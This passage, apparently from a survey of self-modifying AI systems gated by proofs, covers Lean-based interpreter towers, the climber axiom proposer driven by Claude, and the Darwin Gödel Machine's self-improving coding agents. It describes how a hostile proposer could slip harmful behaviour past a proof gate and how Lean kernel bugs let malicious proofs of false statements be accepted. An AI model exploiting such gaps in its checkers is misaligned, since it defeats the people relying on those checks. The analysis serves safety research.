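Amin's project *lean-emerald* runs this example with and without the gate. Without the gate, both changes take effect and (2 3 4) evaluates to 48. The gate admits only the multiplication change. The project also proves that admitted changes never alter the result of a side-effect-free program that ran successfully on the original interpreter. No level has to trust another level's theory for this, because if each change preserves the old results, so does any series of changes.

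A program can also replace the policy that a gate applies. The policy is stored one level up, so the replacement must pass through the gate at that level. Amin's project *lean-grey* proves that such replacements are safe if every policy in the tower, and every policy available as a replacement, admits only changes that preserve the old results. It also shows that this assumption is necessary, because under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a change that makes the built-in operations return 0. The project's demonstration replaces "reject everything" with "accept everything", so the safety theorem doesn't cover that case.

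This assumption comes from outside the tower. A level can check changes to the level below, but not changes to itself. Amin compares this to the way logicians build towers of theories. Amin expects that no program in the tower can verify the assumption for itself, but has not yet formalised this.

In other case studies, the gate controls which theorems and heuristics a system may add, or how it may rewrite programs. Amin's project *defeater* applies the idea to rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't". The gate admits an exception only with a proof that the rule's conclusion fails in the case described. Even so, the system's conclusions may never settle. Suppose one rule derives y, and an exception blocks that rule whenever the level below has concluded y. Level 0 concludes y, so level 1 doesn't, so level 2 does again, and this alternation continues forever, although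 the gate has admitted nothing new since level 0.

### Extending a theory from outside

The project closest to the theories in the tiling literature is *climber*, in which the proposer suggests new axioms for a formal theory. The base theory, T₀, is a small system of propositional logic. Its formulas contain ⊥, basic sentences, "if … then" and a symbol prov, where prov φ is meant to say that T₀ derives φ. It has three axiom schemas and one rule:

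- φ → (ψ → φ)
- (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ))
- ⊥ → φ
- From φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ.

A proposal consists of a new axiom schema and a Lean proof that every instance of it is true. If Lean accepts the proof, the schema is added to the theory. *climber* includes a theorem that every theory built this way is sound, and therefore consistent.

The first worked example adds Peirce's law, ((φ → ψ) → φ) → φ, which is valid in classical logic but not derivable in T₀. The project proves that it isn't derivable by using three truth values, bottom, middle and top. An implication has the value top if its first half is no higher than its second, and otherwise has the value of its second half. Everything T₀ derives always has the value top, but Peirce's law has the value middle when φ is middle and ψ is bottom.

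The second example adds the soundness schema of T₀, and the extended theory T₁ then proves T₀ consistent:

1. Lean proves, by induction on derivations, that everything T₀ derives is true.
2. Since prov φ means that T₀ derives φ, every sentence prov φ → φ is true. The proof of this is the certificate that the gate demands.
3. Lean accepts the certificate, and T₁ consists of T₀ plus the schema prov φ → φ.
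4. The instance for ⊥ is prov ⊥ → ⊥, which says that T₀ is consistent. T₁ derives it at once.

T₀ can't derive prov ⊥ → ⊥, but for a much simpler reason than Gödel's theorem. T₀ has no axioms about prov, so prov ⊥ can have any truth value, and if that value is top, prov ⊥ → ⊥ has the value bottom. T₀ doesn't even satisfy the first of the three rules behind Löb's theorem, that a theory which proves a sentence also proves that the sentence is provable. The example therefore reproduces one step of the finite tower, but the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in it. *climber*'s documentation describes it as a propositional, one-rung skeleton of the full construction.

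The system doesn't tile, because T₁ is approved by Lean from outside rather than by T₀, and Lean's own theory stays fixed throughout. Each new theory is stronger than the last but weaker than Lean's, whereas in the 2013 tower a parent approves an offspring with a weaker theory. The documentation sketches how to add further levels by giving prov a number that shows which theory it refers to. However many levels are added, Lean can't admit a theory as strong as its own, because the certificate would imply that Lean's theory is consistent, which Lean can't prove unless its theory is inconsistent.

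A language model can act as the proposer. In each round, Claude writes a schema and a certificate. If Lean reports an error, Claude sees the message and gets one more try. In typical runs, the gate admits Peirce's law and double-negation elimination, ((φ → ⊥) → ⊥) → φ. T₀ plus Peirce's law already derives every classical tautology, so adding double-negation elimination afterwards yields no new theorems. The gate still admits it because it checks only that a schema is sound, much as the 2013 criterion lets an agent build an inert successor, such as a brick.

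### What remains trusted

Amin writes that only the mechanical kernel remains trusted. Users also have to judge whether the theorem it checks covers what they care about. The tower's policy protects calls that used to work but doesn't restrict calls that used to fail, so a proposer could make one of the latter, such as (2 3 4), do something harmful and still have a valid proof.

Kernels can also contain bugs, though Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, has described Lean's kernel as the one thing that AI agents trained by reinforcement learning "can't fake". In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, the malicious program had to run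 in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted.

The second bug was more serious. Ramana Kumar found that the kernel did not fully check certain nested data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an attacker could exploit this bug even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from dishonest sources. An independently written checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

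*climber* inserts the language model's text into a Lean file and compiles it, which is reasonable protection against unintentional errors. If the model were hostile, the programmers would also have to keep the model's code away from the checker, as the 2014 design requires for its suggester.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that the proofs Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system relies on test results instead of proofs.

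The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system works as follows:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads logs of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one improvement.
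3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, first on ten and then on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

A new agent doesn't have to outperform its parent to join the archive. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent itself. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

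1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that scores 50 per cent and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 20 per cent gets about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05, so weak agents are still sometimes chosen. The best agent's lineage twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems in Python, and on Polyglot, which covers several languages. They compared it with versions that lacked one part of the design.

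| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last version most resembles a line of tiling agents, since each agent builds only on the one before. It made almost no progress. The full system did better because it could return to earlier agents. Much of the gain also didn't depend on self-improvement, since the starting agent could produce an agent that scored 39 per cent on SWE-bench.

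The Polyglot figures in the table come from a subset of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent, about the same as on the subset, but the best agent's score fell to 30.7 per cent. Some of this drop is probably the optimizer's curse. The improvement also carried over to tasks the system hadn't used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. The best agent from the Polyglot run made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the starting agent's 20.0.

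These scores guarantee nothing about later generations. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. But only 51.3 per cent of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, although every parent could. The scores also measure only what the benchmarks test, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour if the benchmarks leave out safety. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

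Later systems change other parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

### Comparison with the 2014 design

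| System | What a proposal must prove | What happens on failure | Who trusts the checker | Who can replace the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 design | The action is worth at least as much as the fallback | The agent performs its fallback | The programmers, and A1 when it builds A0 | The agent, if its current verifier accepts a proof |
| Gated tower | Every call that worked before gives the same result | The interpreter stays as it was | People who rely on Lean | Programs can replace a policy through the gate above it, but only people can replace Lean's kernel |
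| climber | Every instance of the new schema is true | The proposer gets one retry, then the theory stays as it was | People who rely on Lean | Only people |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Nothing, but the new agent must run and be able to edit code | The system discards the new agent and keeps the archive | Researchers who accept test scores as evidence | Only people |

The gated tower's fallback is to keep running unchanged, like a Gödel machine's. The tower avoids the difficulty this fallback causes for a Gödel machine because its policy compares the old and new interpreters one call at a time, without estimating the value of possible future changes.

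Only the 2014 design requires an agent to justify its successor's checker. In the other systems, people supply that justification, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The two-rule agent with a fixed theory also relies on its programmers for that justification.

People who rely on Lean can at least replace the program that checks its proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares independently written checkers on a shared set of tests. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a checker written in Lean, which can check Lean's whole mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original checker. Because it is a Lean program, its developers can use Lean to prove properties of it, and they have begun to. A finished proof could show that the checker follows the rules of Lean's theory, but not that those rules are consistent.
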